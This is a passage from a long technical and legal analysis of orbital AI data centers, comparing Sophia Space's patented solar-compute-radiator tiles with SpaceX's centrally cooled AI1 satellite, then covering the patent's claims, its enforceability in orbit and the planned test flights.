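| Cooling parts that can jam or leak | None with graphite | Pumps, valves, pipes and joints |
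| Processors | About 2,300 Jetson Orins, slightly slowed | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

Passive cooling doesn't save mass at this size. A millimeter of solid graphite and a thin aluminum skin weigh 3 kilograms per square meter, or 1.7 tons over 579 tiles. With 25 W chips, Sophia Space could thin the graphite to 0.3 mm, cutting the total to about 0.7 tons. This would raise the temperature drop in the spreader from 4 °C to 13 °C, which the tiles run cool enough to tolerate. A 110-square-meter radiator weighs 0.55 tons at 5 kilograms per square meter, the value in *Orbital Data Centers*. This comparison is slightly biased toward the central box, because the tile's graphite and aluminum also stiffen the solar array, while AI1's array needs separate backing.

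The estimated weights of the two complete satellites are too close to show which design is lighter. SpaceX's target of 70 kW per ton implies a weight of 2.1 tons at peak power. 579 tiles and their share of a satellite bus would weigh about 2.5 tons if they weighed as much per square meter as the large module, which is estimated at 15 tons. Neither company has published a measured satellite weight.

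Wiring isn't a deciding factor at this size either. Bringing in 150 kW from an array with a 70-meter span takes about 55 kilograms of copper, assuming a 2% power loss and the 160 volts that the space station's arrays use.

Reliability favors the tile. A puncture in a graphite sheet leaves a small hole, but a puncture in a pipe can drain the loop. If *r* is the number of punctures per square meter per year, the chance that a radiator of area A gets through t years without one is

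chance = e^(−r × A × t)

At a rate of one puncture per 1,000 square meters per year, chosen only for illustration, 110 square meters of radiator would have a 58% chance of going five years without a puncture. AI1's redundant loops and shielding make sense at those odds, but they add weight.

A satellite with a central design may also have enough electricity for a heavy job but have to slow down because it can't shed the heat, according to GeekRadar. A tile reaches its power limit before its cooling limit. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that antennas and solar panels can block a radiator's view of space, and warns that a burst of AI work just before an eclipse may leave stored heat with little opportunity to escape. A radiator keeps emitting in the dark, though, so this would mainly be a problem if the operator slowed the pumps to save the batteries.

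### Does central cooling stop scaling?

Alkalai argues that tiles will be the better choice as satellites grow. "Bringing everything into a bus can only be done until a certain level," he told GeekWire, "and then it becomes almost impossible to do." He didn't say what that level is.

It is probably not 150 kW. AI1's cooling system has to reject about twice as much heat as the space station's with about a quarter of the radiator area, which is physically reasonable because AI1's radiators run hotter. Neither SpaceX's cooling system nor Sophia Space's has been tested in orbit.

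Alkalai's argument gets stronger at ten times the power. A 1.5 MW satellite would need more than 1,100 square meters of radiator at AI1's temperature. The liquid would travel about three times as far, so the operator would need more pumping power or wider pipes. At the illustrative rate above, a radiator that size would almost certainly be punctured within five years, so the designers would have to divide it into many loops, each with its own valves.

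The wiring scales worse than the cooling. Ten times the power must travel about three times as far, so at the same voltage and percentage loss, the mass of copper grows a hundredfold, to more than 5 tons. A higher voltage would sharply reduce the copper needed, but in low orbit the thin ionized gas around a satellite can cause arcs between exposed conductors at a few hundred volts. A designer would have to insulate the array carefully or accept the extra copper.

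These penalties grow, but they don't amount to "almost impossible". *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* does support Alkalai's preference at very large sizes. It proposes tile-like panels for a 16 MW satellite, where they eliminate the separate solar panel structure and much of the power distribution. However, according to *Rings in the Sky*, the company Cowboy Space has sketched a conventional satellite with about 4,800 square meters of solar panels. At AI1's output per square meter, those panels would produce around 1.2 MW. The radiators in the sketch look about as large as the solar panels, which is several times what a hot radiator needs, so the drawing may not be to scale.

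SpaceX can also avoid the problem by not building larger satellites. Eight or nine AI1s, each with its own short loops and wires, would supply a megawatt of computing. Each would need its own bus, but none would have to unfold and steer a sheet 60 meters on a side. Alkalai's argument would be decisive only if customers needed one very large satellite more than several medium ones. The main reason to want a single large satellite is fast communication between processors, which is the tile design's greatest weakness.

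### Turyshev's model

In *Orbital Data Centers* (May 1, 2026), Slava Turyshev of JPL, where most of the tile's inventors work, concludes that orbital data centers are technically feasible but not automatically competitive with those on the ground. Tomaswick (2026) brought the paper to a wider audience in late November with *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*.

The model begins with 1 MW delivered to the computers in a nearly eclipse-free orbit. Turyshev adds 25% for converters, cooling, pointing and communications, so the satellite needs 1.25 MW. AI1's array power is also 1.25 times its average payload power. With allowances for electrical losses, short interruptions in sunlight and aging cells, the array has to cover 5,640 square meters.

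The radiator runs at 77 °C. Turyshev's equation divides the heat by what each square meter can emit, minus what it absorbs:

A = P ÷ (ε × F × σ × T⁴ − q)

F is the view factor, the share of the radiator's view that is open to space, and q is the heat absorbed from the surroundings. Turyshev sets F at 0.85 and q at 150 W per square meter. The required area is then 1,250,000 ÷ (651 − 150), or about 2,500 square meters. This is the area of emitting surface, although Tomaswick describes it as the area of the radiator panels. Panels that emit equally well from both faces would need half that area.

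The array and radiator together weigh 29 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. The frame, thrusters, communications, shielding and packaging add 5 to 30 more, for a total of 34 to 59. Even with no losses, aging or absorbed heat, the array and radiator would weigh 23 kilograms per kilowatt.

SpaceX's target is about 14 kilograms per kilowatt for the entire satellite, well below Turyshev's idealized minimum. The two figures differ mainly because they assume different hardware. Turyshev assumes arrays that produce 100 W per kilogram, from a surveyed range of 30 to 165. At 165 W per kilogram, AI1's array would weigh 0.9 tons. With 0.55 tons of radiators and a half-ton computer, that would leave less than 200 kilograms of the target mass for the frame, batteries, thrusters, lasers, pumps and liquid. To reach its target, SpaceX needs lighter arrays or radiators than those in Turyshev's tables. The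 target is physically possible, but it should count as a goal until SpaceX weighs a finished satellite.

Turyshev notes that the model can't replace a detailed thermal analysis, because it treats the radiator as a single surface at one temperature and averages the heat from the surroundings. It represents the processors only by their power demand. The 1 MW satellite illustrates how the quantities scale, but Turyshev's preferred design is a constellation of 100 kW satellites.

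Those smaller satellites would weigh about 5 tons each. According to the model, matching the growth in US data center demand between 2023 and 2028 would take 170,000 to 461,000 of them. At Tomaswick's figure of up to four satellites per Falcon 9, launching them over five years would take at least 42,500 launches, or more than 160 a week. Tomaswick incorrectly gives the total as almost 9,000.

The objection about radiator size barely applies to tiles. Toward the end of its life, Turyshev's array generates about 1.44 MW from 5,640 square meters, or 255 W per square meter, almost the same as the patent application's example tile. If the chips were spread across the back of the array, it would radiate their heat at about 9 °C without separate panels. Turyshev's concerns about coolant leaks, pumping power and keeping the Sun off the radiators also no longer apply. Turyshev recommends designs that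 absorb little outside heat and survive punctures, as the tile does.

The rest of the model applies fully to tiles, including the parts covering the solar array, batteries, radiation protection and replacements. Turyshev's economic test also depends on the weight of the whole satellite, which tiles don't clearly reduce.

Turyshev points out that longer data paths between processors and more switching increase the power a satellite uses for things other than computing, which counts against tiles in particular. A tile design may use the power it saves on pumps to run optical transceivers.

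*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* finds cooling manageable even with a pumped loop. Each of its 2 kW nodes has a 2 by 3 meter radiator that weighs about 5 kilograms. This works out to 0.8 kilograms per square meter, less than half the lightest value in Turyshev's range. But the radiator is much larger than it needs to be. At 80 °C, a panel of about 1.4 square meters that emits from both faces could shed 2 kW. Even at Turyshev's heavier 5 kilograms per square meter, that smaller panel would weigh only 7 kilograms, so the paper's weight estimate is reasonable.

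However, the excess area could cause the water in the panel's pipes to freeze. If the heat spread evenly over both faces of the full panel, the panel would settle near -20 °C. The paper's design relies on constant sunlight, with help from the Earth's heat, to prevent this. The smaller radiator may be a better choice.

### Which work suits which design

Kyber Galaxy packs its 72 GPUs close together to run large AI models, which require processors to exchange data constantly. The blades plug directly into a board called a midplane, which connects the processors without internal cables (NVIDIA, 2026).

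In a dense rack on the ground, each Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with the others, counting both directions. Matching that rate between tiles would take 18 optical transceivers per GPU, each running at 800 gigabits per second. At around 15 W each, the transceivers would draw about 270 W, more than the example tile generates, so a network of tiles can't match the rack's data rate with today's optical parts.

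A tile also couldn't power such a GPU, which needs even more electricity than an H100. If Kyber Galaxy uses AI1's full average of 120 kW, each GPU and its share of the CPUs and switches draw about 1.7 kW, the usable output of eight example tiles. Heat would be an obstacle too, because a 1 mm graphite sheet would need a temperature difference of roughly 600 °C to spread 1.7 kW from a chip-sized spot over enough radiator to shed it at 259 W per square meter. Graphite thick enough to reduce that difference to 30 °C would weigh nearly 40 kilograms per square meter. A processor like this needs a liquid loop or a very capable vapor chamber.

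Small models can fit on a single module. The largest Jetson Orin has 64 gigabytes of memory, enough for a mid-sized language model, but the speed of that memory limits how fast it can generate text. To produce each token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, the Orin usually has to read all the model's active weights from memory, which it does at about 200 gigabytes per second. A model with 20 gigabytes of active weights could therefore generate at most ten tokens per second for a single user. That is acceptable for labeling images or summarizing sensor data, but slow for an AI agent working through a long task. Grouping requests would raise the total output but not the speed for each user.

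Turyshev divides orbital computing into three kinds of work, which helps in choosing a design. The most promising is processing satellite data in orbit, because it reduces how much data the satellite has to send down. This work suits tiles very well, since each tile can process its own images. NVIDIA reports that Planet Labs already uses the Orin on some of its imaging satellites.

Turyshev ranks computing inside a communications network next, because the network already pays for the satellites' pointing and ground links. Tiles could handle tasks such as routing and caching, but the operator may find it easier to add a few processors to its existing satellites. SpaceX has a clear advantage here, since AI1 would send its results down through Starlink.

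The hardest case is general computing for users on the ground. Turyshev thinks the only jobs with a chance are those that need a lot of computing, little data from Earth and no quick answer, such as rendering video or running the same simulation thousands of times with different inputs. These jobs divide easily into independent parts, so tiles could run them. Tiles are not well suited to running the largest AI models for people on Earth, which is the market SpaceX and Nvidia want.

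Both designs are limited by how fast they can send data to Earth. Tomaswick reports that a laser link with a peak of 200 gigabits per second averages only 13 to 26 gigabits per second, because it needs clear skies and a ground station in view. That is easily enough for text from a language model but may be too slow for large scientific datasets.

Sophia Space could close part of the gap with newer chips. Planet Labs plans to move to the Jetson Thor, the Orin's successor, which draws up to 130 W. The example tile could run one Thor at full power. Running two would require a tile that generates about 325 W, close to the most that today's satellite solar cells can produce at a tile's operating temperature.

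## What the patent covers and how far it can be enforced

Caltech and Sophia Space can stop rivals from making, using or selling a design only if their patent's claims cover it. The claims are the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define the invention. A patent doesn't give its owners permission to build their own design, which could still infringe someone else's patent.

The inventors first filed a provisional application, titled "Space Server Farms", on October 3, 2023. This secured a filing date and allowed a year to file a full application, which followed on the last possible day, October 3, 2024. The patent office published the full application in April 2025 and granted the patent 15 months later. The patent should last until October 2044 if the owners pay the maintenance fees. The company hopes to launch data centers by the early 2030s, so the patent could protect them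 for somewhat more than ten years.

The 20 claims discussed below come from the published application, *Space-Based Data Centers*. The granted claims may be narrower, because applicants often add limits during examination to distinguish their invention from earlier ones. Some of the wording has probably changed too, because several of the published claims refer to "the at least one orbital server module" although claim 1 calls for more than one, and examiners usually ask applicants to fix such mismatches.

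### What the grant shows

The grant means an examiner judged the claims new and non-obvious. A claim is new if no single earlier publication or product contains everything in it. It is non-obvious if an engineer in the field, knowing the earlier work, would not have found the combination obvious. The application must also explain the invention well enough for such an engineer to build it, but the patent office doesn't require or test a prototype.

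None of the patent's 20 claims specifies a temperature, an efficiency or a cost, so the grant is not evidence that a tile stays cool in orbit, that 92% of its power reaches the processors, or that customers could afford it.

Examiners also make mistakes, so a granted patent can still be challenged. Until April 14, 2027, nine months after the grant, anyone other than the owners can ask the patent office's appeal board to review the patent on almost any ground. After that, the board considers only arguments based on earlier patents and publications. A challenger in court has to prove a patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the board's.

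A challenger would probably start with Caltech's own Space Solar Power Project, which had already worked on thin, folding sheets that combined solar cells with electronics for beaming power. The challenger could argue that replacing the transmitter with a computer was obvious, and might cite DeMillo's account of how Alkalai suggested putting a server on the solar power design. The owners could answer that claim 1 requires much more than a server on a solar panel. Those requirements make the claim harder to invalidate but easier for a rival to avoid.

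### Claim 1, element by element

A product infringes a claim only if it has every element of that claim. Leaving out one element usually avoids infringement, but under the doctrine of equivalents, a court can treat a substitute as the missing element if it does the same job in substantially the same way. Adding parts doesn't avoid infringement, because "comprising" in a claim means "including at least".

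Claim 1 has eight elements:

1. There are two or more orbital server modules, "configured to be deployed in space".
2. Each module has a communication system that links it to the others to form a complete data center.
3. Each module has a command system that can adapt when the number of modules changes.
4. Each module has two or more tiles arranged in a plane.
5. Each tile has solar cells on one face, radiator panels on the other, and electronics spread out sideways between them.
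6. Each electronic component gets its power from nearby solar cells and passes its heat to the radiator panel beneath it.
7. Some of the tiles are compute tiles, with processors and memory.
8. Some of the tiles are support tiles, with network switches and energy storage.

The layers and the short paths for power and heat make the tile unusual. The other elements limit the claim to a data center built from several satellites.

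Claim 1 doesn't mention passive cooling or exclude pumps. The application allows tiny liquid channels as a heat spreader, so a tile with a small pump that moved liquid over its own radiator could still have every element of the claim, as long as the heat left through the panel beneath the chip.

Claim 1 requires separate compute and support tiles, but Sophia Space appears to put processors, a battery and a switch in every tile. If every tile does both jobs, a court might find that the satellite has no separate support tiles. The owners could respond that "tile" in the claim can mean what the description calls a quad. The description supports this to some extent, because the "compute tile" in one drawing has the same parts as a compute quad in the next. If a court rejected that argument, Sophia Space's own satellites would fall outside claim 1, and a rival could copy them without infringing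 it.

### The other 19 claims

The remaining claims are dependent, so each includes all the elements of claim 1 and adds at least one more. A product that avoids claim 1 therefore avoids them too. They serve mainly as a fallback, because a narrower claim can survive even if a challenger invalidates claim 1.

| Claims | What they add |
|---|---|
| 2–6 | A heat spreader that touches at least some of the components; graphite or heat pipes as its material; a segmented or flexible form for folding |
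| 7 | Aluminum cladding as the radiator |
| 8–10 | A thermal break, filled mostly with empty space or mostly with insulation |
| 11, 15 | Solar cells that all face the same way; a flat, thin array |
| 12 | Several thrusters for changing orbit, steering and keeping position |
| 13–14 | Flexible circuit boards; a module that stays folded until it reaches orbit |
| 16–19 | Two or more processors per compute tile; power converters; batteries; switches that route data between compute tiles |
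| 20 | Groups of three compute tiles and one support tile |

Dependent claims also show how broad claim 1 is. Courts presume that each one adds something, so a claim that adds a thermal break implies that claim 1 covers tiles without one. A rival therefore couldn't avoid infringing claim 1 by removing the gap behind the solar cells or replacing the graphite with another material.

The description also explains, step by step, how to deploy modules and replace old ones, but none of the claims covers those methods.

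### Three designs compared with claim 1

| Element of claim 1 | One tile on a host satellite | Satellites with pumped loops | Satellites built to Google's patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more modules | No | Yes | Optional |
| Links that form one data center | No | Probably | Optional |
| Command system that adapts to the number of modules | No | Possibly | Optional |
| Two or more tiles in a plane | No | No | Optional |
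| Solar cells, electronics and radiator in layers | Yes | No | Possible |
| Local power, and a radiator beneath each component | Yes | No | Possible |
| Separate compute and support tiles | No | No | Optional |

Sophia Space's first flight will carry one tile with four GPUs on an Apex satellite, according to GeekWire. The tile has the layers that claim 1 requires, but the claim also requires an array of tiles and a group of modules, so a rival could sell a satellite with one such tile without infringing it.

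The same problem affects most of the company's planned products. The 40-tile array and the 2,500-tile data center in Aerospace America's list would each be a single module if flown alone. The claim would cover them only if a customer linked at least two of them into one data center. The company's planned constellation of four to six satellites could be its first system with every element the claim requires.

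Selling a part can also infringe if the seller knows the buyer will use it in an infringing system and the part has no other substantial use. That rule is unlikely to help the owners against a seller of tiles, because a tile is also useful by itself on an observation satellite. A claim to a single tile could give them stronger protection. They could seek one in a continuation, a new application based on the same description, but only if they filed it before the July grant. The company's announcement, reprinted by Pipeline, doesn't mention a continuation.

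SpaceX's AI1 uses a pumped loop to carry heat from a central computer to separate radiators. It has no tiles, and its processors don't sit between solar cells and radiator panels. The doctrine of equivalents probably wouldn't help the patent's owners, because pumping heat to a distant panel is a different way of cooling a chip.

Alkalai agrees, and told GeekWire that the designs planned by SpaceX and Starcloud raise no question of infringement because they don't appear to use passive cooling. His conclusion is consistent with claim 1 as published, although the decisive difference is the layout rather than the pump. His statement applies to the designs known in July 2026 and wouldn't stop the patent's owners from objecting if either company later adopted tiles.

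On November 10, 2026, Google received US patent 12,790,035, "Artificial intelligence satellite module", which has 39 claims. According to Nebula's *Google patents satellite module with built-in AI chip and solar cooling*, the first claim covers a satellite module with solar cells on one side of a panel and power wiring on the other. An AI processor sits next to the panel, and a layer containing several heat pipes radiates the processor's heat. The claim requires only one module with one chip.

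Only a product can infringe a patent, so whether Google infringes Caltech's depends on what it builds. The Decoder's *AI in space requires new cooling tech and cheap rockets* reports that Google's Suncatcher design relies mainly on heat pipes and dedicated radiator surfaces. If the pipes carry heat to a radiator that isn't beneath the chip, the satellite lacks an element of Caltech's claim. Google could also avoid the claim by leaving out the separate support tiles. It would infringe only if it built several linked satellites, each with an array of compute and support tiles that shed heat directly through their backs.

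Google's patent may be a greater risk to Sophia Space than Caltech's is to Google. A graphite tile avoids Google's first claim because it has no heat pipes. But heat pipes are one of the options in Caltech's application, and Sophia Space may need them if it moves to more powerful processors. Even a single tile with heat pipes could infringe if a court considered a chip a few millimeters behind the solar cells to be "adjacent" to the panel, and owning the Caltech patent would not be a defense.

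The best defense would be to challenge Google's claim with Caltech's own application. That application, published five weeks before Google filed on May 8, 2025, describes solar cells, an AI processor, heat pipes and a radiator in one thin stack. Google would have to show that its arrangement of wiring, chip and pipes was a non-obvious improvement. The patent examiner allowed Google's claim, possibly after considering Caltech's application. Sophia Space has until August 10, 2027, to request the broader kind of review. Google has more applications pending, including one for a satellite module with solar-powered AI chips that Nebula dates to November 12.

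### Infringement on the ground and in orbit

A US patent normally applies only inside the United States, where it covers making, using, selling, offering for sale and importing the invention. Infringement would be easiest to prove if the modules were built in an American factory. Claim 1 covers modules "configured to be deployed in space", so building them could infringe before they reach orbit.

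However, the claim covers several modules, each with its tiles in a plane. A manufacturer might argue that it had built only one module at a time, or that a folded module isn't yet planar. The second argument would be weak if the manufacturer had unfolded the module for testing. The law firm Knobbe Martens recommends claiming the units that a company assembles on Earth before launch and, for methods such as repairs in orbit, the steps that ground control performs. By that standard, a claim to one finished tile would have been more useful than a claim to a whole orbital data center.

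US law also applies to a company that ships most of an invention's parts abroad and arranges for someone to assemble them there. It is unsettled whether assembly in orbit counts as assembly abroad.

Under section 105 of the patent statute, which Congress added in 1990, an invention in space counts as being inside the country if it is aboard a spacecraft "under the jurisdiction or control of the United States." GovInfo's *Title 35—Patents*, the government's official text, gives two exceptions: spacecraft that an international agreement deals with separately, such as the International Space Station, and spacecraft on another country's registry.

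The second exception could let a rival avoid liability. Under a UN convention with 77 parties, a "launching state" enters each space object in its registry. Stevens and Hopfinger, writing for the law firm Sterne Kessler in 2020, explain that a launching state can be the country that launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A satellite can therefore have several launching states, which agree on which one registers it. The lawyers suggest that an American company could copy a competitor's patented device, register it in a country where the competitor has no patent, and avoid liability for using it in orbit. But if the company built the device in the United States, it would already have infringed there. The loophole works best for satellites that a company both builds and registers abroad.

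A foreign satellite might still pass through the United States on its way to a launch pad in Florida. Importing a patented invention normally infringes the patent, but Stevens and Hopfinger point to an exception for vehicles in the country only temporarily. This exception might protect the satellite's owner, depending on the satellite's home country.

### Serving American customers from a foreign satellite

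The loophole would matter most if a foreign operator used tiles to sell computing to Americans. Courts have considered similar cases involving equipment on the ground. In *Decca v. United States* (1976), the court decided whether equipment abroad counted as used in the United States by asking who owned it, where its operators controlled it and where people benefited from it. In 2005, the maker of the BlackBerry argued that it didn't infringe a patent on wireless email because part of its system was in Canada. The court disagreed because American users controlled the system by sending and receiving messages, and benefited from it.

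Smallshaw (2025) argues in *Solving a Patent Infringement Loophole for Objects in Outer Space* that the same reasoning should apply to satellites. A customer in Ohio who sends a job to an orbital data center makes its processors run and receives the results. On this reading, the exception for foreign-registered satellites only makes section 105 inapplicable, and courts go back to the BlackBerry test. Most commentators read the exception as a rule that inventions on these satellites never count as being in the United States.

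Congress's purpose supports Smallshaw's interpretation. A House committee wrote in 1988 that the exceptions would give negotiators flexibility over the space station, and didn't mention private companies trying to avoid patents. The statute's wording is less helpful. A second paragraph of section 105 treats inventions on a foreign-registered satellite as being in the United States if the country of registry has specifically agreed to this with the US government. Such agreements would matter much less if American customers were enough to bring a satellite under US patent law. Smallshaw could reply that the agreements would still cover satellites with no American customers, but a foreign operator would have a strong defense. Smallshaw calls the interpretation novel, so the patent's owners shouldn't count on it.

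Holding patents in the countries where rivals might register their satellites is more reliable. Smallshaw estimates that the official fees for one patent in all 77 member countries would exceed $750,000 over its lifetime, excluding legal and translation costs. Technology companies typically choose two to six countries for an important invention. Enforcement also varies by country, and Smallshaw notes that India and Russia, which both launch satellites, score below average in a US Chamber of Commerce comparison.

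It is probably too late for Caltech to start filing abroad. Foreign applications were generally due within a year of the provisional application, by October 2024, and the published application now counts as prior art against almost any new one. The July announcement mentions only the US patent. If that is the only one, it can't be enforced against a company that builds tiles abroad, registers them abroad and serves customers there.

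Proving infringement would also be difficult. Stevens and Hopfinger point out that a satellite may never return to Earth for inspection. Telescopes might show a large flat sheet without separate radiators, but not how its owner divided the switches and batteries among the tiles. A court could order an American company to hand over its design documents, but getting them from a foreign operator would be much harder.

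### The other joint owner and the government

Sophia Space and Caltech jointly own the patent. The US statute, as published on GovInfo, lets each joint owner make, use and sell the invention without the other's consent and without sharing the proceeds, unless they agree otherwise. Courts have held that each owner can grant non-exclusive licenses and that all owners must normally join an infringement lawsuit.

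Without a contract that says otherwise, Caltech could therefore license the patent to a competitor of Sophia Space or block a lawsuit by refusing to join. Startups that work with universities usually negotiate exclusive rights to prevent this. Sterne Kessler advises partners in such projects to agree at the start on who controls patent filings, licensing and enforcement. Sophia Space and Caltech have a research agreement, but the announcement doesn't say who may license the patent or sue. An investor would need to see those terms before treating the patent as the company's exclusive property.

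The application states that NASA funded the work through its JPL contract and that the US government has "certain rights in the invention". Under the Bayh-Dole Act, the 1980 law on federally funded inventions, a university can keep the patent, but the government normally receives a permanent, free license to use the invention or have contractors use it on its behalf. NASA or the Space Force could therefore hire another company to build tile satellites without owing Caltech or Sophia Space anything for the patent. That weakens the patent in one of Sophia Space's target markets, since the company's announcement lists national security among the sources of demand.

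The act also gives the government march-in rights. If the owners don't take reasonable steps to bring an invention into use, the funding agency can require them to license it to someone else. No agency is known to have forced a license this way in the law's first four decades, and the risk is small for a company that is actively building tiles. A more practical restriction is that exclusive licenses for the US market generally require the licensee to manufacture substantially in the United States. Owners also have to report federally funded inventions on time and formally choose to keep the rights, or they can lose them. Sterne Kessler recommends checking early that these steps were taken, before investors or a buyer discover a gap.

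### Licensing the tile

Alkalai says the company would rather license the patent than use it to keep others out. "Why would somebody fight it? They could license it," he told GeekWire. He expects tiles to become the standard design for orbital data centers, in which case licensing could become a separate business.

A rival would pay for a license only if that were cheaper than designing around the claims. If the granted version of claim 1 resembles the published one, avoiding it might cost very little. A rival could put a switch and a battery in every tile, or build one large satellite instead of several, and keep the tile's cooling advantage either way. Moving the radiators away from the chips would also avoid the claim, but it would lose the cooling advantage that is the reason for using tiles.

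The company may have more to sell in its engineering knowledge. Sterne Kessler suggests keeping manufacturing tolerances, the materials that join chips to their cooling hardware, and calibration data from orbit as trade secrets, because competitors can't learn them by watching a satellite from the ground. For a tile, good thermal joints matter more than almost anything in the published claims. A license that included tested joints and flight data would be much harder to design around, but Sophia Space can't offer the flight data until a tile has worked in orbit.

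## Testing the tiles in orbit and paying for a constellation

Sophia Space plans to collect its first flight data from a single tile on a satellite built by Apex, a Los Angeles company that makes standardized satellite buses. Sophia Space (2026) announced its choice of Apex on June 23. The tile will be the first to fly, and customers that DeMillo didn't name will run tests on it, according to Via Satellite's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Selects Apex Space Bus for Orbital Compute Demo* (2026).

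### The Apex flight

Sources give different dates for the flight of a complete tile. In February 2026, Payload reported that it would fly in late 2027 or early 2028. The American Bazaar gave late 2027 in April, and since June Sophia Space has said only 2027. The later dates seem more likely. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research service, lists a 15-month lead time for another Apex bus, the GEO Aries. If Apex needs as long for this one, a bus ordered in June 2026 would be ready around September 2027. Engineers would still have to attach the tile, test the satellite and wait for a rocket.

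Apex will supply its Nova satellite bus. Published figures for Nova differ, probably because Apex sells it in several configurations. Contrary Research gives a payload of 300 kilograms and an average power of 1 kW, while SpaceNews gives 1 to 2 kW. Design & Development Today's *Apex Space Announces Nova Satellite Bus Platform* gives more than 2.5 kW and 500 kilograms for a fully equipped Nova. Any of these versions could easily carry a tile, which probably weighs only a few kilograms.

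The basic Nova also fits the adapter on which SpaceX launches many customers' satellites together, so Sophia Space could buy part of a launch for a few million dollars instead of a whole Falcon 9 for around $70 million. But customers on a shared rocket have to accept its orbit, and Sophia Space hasn't said where the tile will fly. In an ordinary low orbit, the tile would be in darkness about a third of the time. That would be a good test of repeated heating and cooling, but not of the nearly constant sunlight that the design assumes.

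The tile will probably carry four Nvidia Jetson Orins. Alkalai promised "a tile with four GPUs" without naming the model, but Payload's February article names the Orin. Sophia Space also offers Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to an unofficial copy of its web page *Orbital compute and data centers*. The Jetson Thor belongs to that generation, but four Thors at full power would need about 520 W, twice what the patent application's example tile generates.

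Even four Orins may need more power than the tile can supply, since they draw 240 W at full power and the example tile delivers about 207 W after conversion losses. According to Payload, tiles are designed neither to draw power from the host satellite nor to supply power to it. The Nova could easily provide the missing 33 W, which would allow a proper test of the cooling but hide a shortfall in the tile's own power supply. Sophia Space should therefore publish how much electricity came from the tile and how much from the Nova.

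### Ground tests

Engineers could settle much of the cooling question before launch by testing a tile in a thermal vacuum chamber. They pump out the air, cool the walls with liquid nitrogen to about -190 °C and heat one side of the test object with lamps. Walls that cold emit less than 3 W per square meter, so a radiator facing them behaves almost as it would facing deep space. A tile one meter across fits in many existing chambers. Gravity does not change how heat flows through graphite, though it does affect the liquid in heat pipes.

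Sophia Space planned to build its first two tiles and begin ground tests in 2026. DeMillo said the company would make demonstration tiles for environmental testing once the designs were complete, according to SpaceNews' *Sophia Space claims $10 million in seed round*. In July, GeekWire published a company photograph of tiles being assembled at a Sophia Space laboratory. The company has therefore built at least some hardware, but it has not reported temperatures from a chamber test. Such a test would cost less than a flight and be nearly as informative about the basic heat balance.

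The flight is most valuable for testing the combined effects of months of radiation, ultraviolet light and orbital temperature cycles, which a chamber can't easily reproduce all at once.

### What the flight has to measure

An orbital flight will test Sophia Space's main technical claim, that the tile's cooling works, only if the processors run at full power for long enough to warm the whole tile. An Orin can run at settings as low as 15 W. Four of them would then give off 60 W, and almost any design could keep them cool. Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Taps Apex for 2027 Demo Flight* describes a computing test, in which the tile will take data from sensors on the satellite and run AI models for image processing and other tasks. That could show customers that the tile is useful, but it would not by itself prove that the cooling works.

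The length of the test needed depends on how much heat the tile stores. A 4-kilogram tile takes roughly 3,500 joules to warm by one degree. With its radiator near the predicted 9 °C, it would get within a few percent of its final temperature in about 45 minutes.

| What to measure | How | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and radiator temperatures | Run all four processors at full power in steady sunlight for at least 45 minutes | No chip reaches 85 °C or slows down to protect itself |
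| Heat leak from the sunlit side | Repeat the run at several power levels, including idle | A leak of around 18 W; without shiny film it could exceed 200 W |
| Behavior in eclipses | Record temperatures and voltages over hundreds of orbits | Processors, memory and battery recover every time |
| Error rates | Count memory errors, crashes and restarts, and note where they occur | The software recovers without help from the ground |
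| Change over months | Repeat the same full-power run every month for a year | Similar temperatures at the same power and Sun angle |

No thermometer reads the leak directly, but engineers can calculate it from the radiator's temperature:

T⁴ = (P + L + E) ÷ (ε × σ × A)

P is the electrical power that turns into heat in the tile, L is the heat that leaks in from the solar cells, and E is the infrared absorbed from the Earth. The other symbols are those of the Stefan-Boltzmann law. If engineers plot T⁴ against P for several power levels, the points should lie on a nearly straight line. The slope gives the radiator's emissivity, and the line's height at P = 0 gives L and E together. The solar cells cool quickly in the Earth's shadow and the leak almost stops, so readings taken during eclipses help to separate L from E.

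Measuring an idle tile is the most sensitive test for heat leaking through the insulation. With good insulation, the back of an idle tile should be near -75 °C, but a 100 W leak would raise it to about -40 °C. At full power, the same leak would warm the radiator by only about 16 °C. The engineers may have to keep idle runs short to protect the memory and battery from the cold.

The satellite can distort the results. If the Nova's body were at 20 °C and filled a fifth of the radiator's view, it would warm the radiator from 9 °C to about 23 °C. Heat can also flow through the bracket that holds the tile. An aluminum bracket 10 centimeters long with a cross section of 5 square centimeters carries about 1 W for each degree of difference between its ends, so a satellite body 20 °C colder than the tile would draw about 20 W from it. Engineers could correct for this heat flow by placing temperature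 sensors at both ends of the bracket.

### From one tile to thousands

If one tile stays cool, thousands in a flat sheet should too, because tiles share no heat. A single tile loses a little heat through its edges, but the edges have only 4% of the area of the back, so this hardly affects the comparison.

The flight can't test whether a large sheet unfolds, holds its shape or points accurately, because the Nova will steer and a single tile has nothing to unfold. It also can't test a network of thousands of tiles. Caltech is still working on the large deployable structures that future data centers would need, under the research agreement described by Pipeline.

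One tile also provides too little operating time to predict how often tiles will fail. If no failures occur in n processor-years, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n per year, with 95% confidence. Four processors that run for a year without a failure give a limit of 0.75 per year, which is still compatible with half of the processors failing every year.

To show that fewer than about 5% of processors fail each year, Sophia Space would need 60 processor-years without a failure. Fifteen tiles would take a year to accumulate that, while four satellites with 40 tiles each would take about five weeks. Memory errors are far more common than chip failures, so a single tile could measure their rate within weeks or months.

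### Software on Kepler's satellites

Sophia Space ran its first test in orbit on satellites belonging to Kepler Communications, a Canadian company whose network relays data by laser. Kepler launched ten of them on January 11, 2026, and The American Bazaar reports that they carry about 40 Nvidia Orin processors. Sophia Space plans to use chips from the same family in its tiles, so the satellites are a realistic place to try its operating system, SOOS.

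The two companies agreed on the trial in April. They planned to upload SOOS to one satellite, then start and configure it across six GPUs on two spacecraft. On November 18, Sophia Space announced that the software was installed on multiple Kepler satellites. EconoTimes, citing Payload, reported that SOOS ran on several processors aboard each of two spacecraft and moved between the spacecraft over a laser link. Sophia Space didn't confirm this in its announcement.

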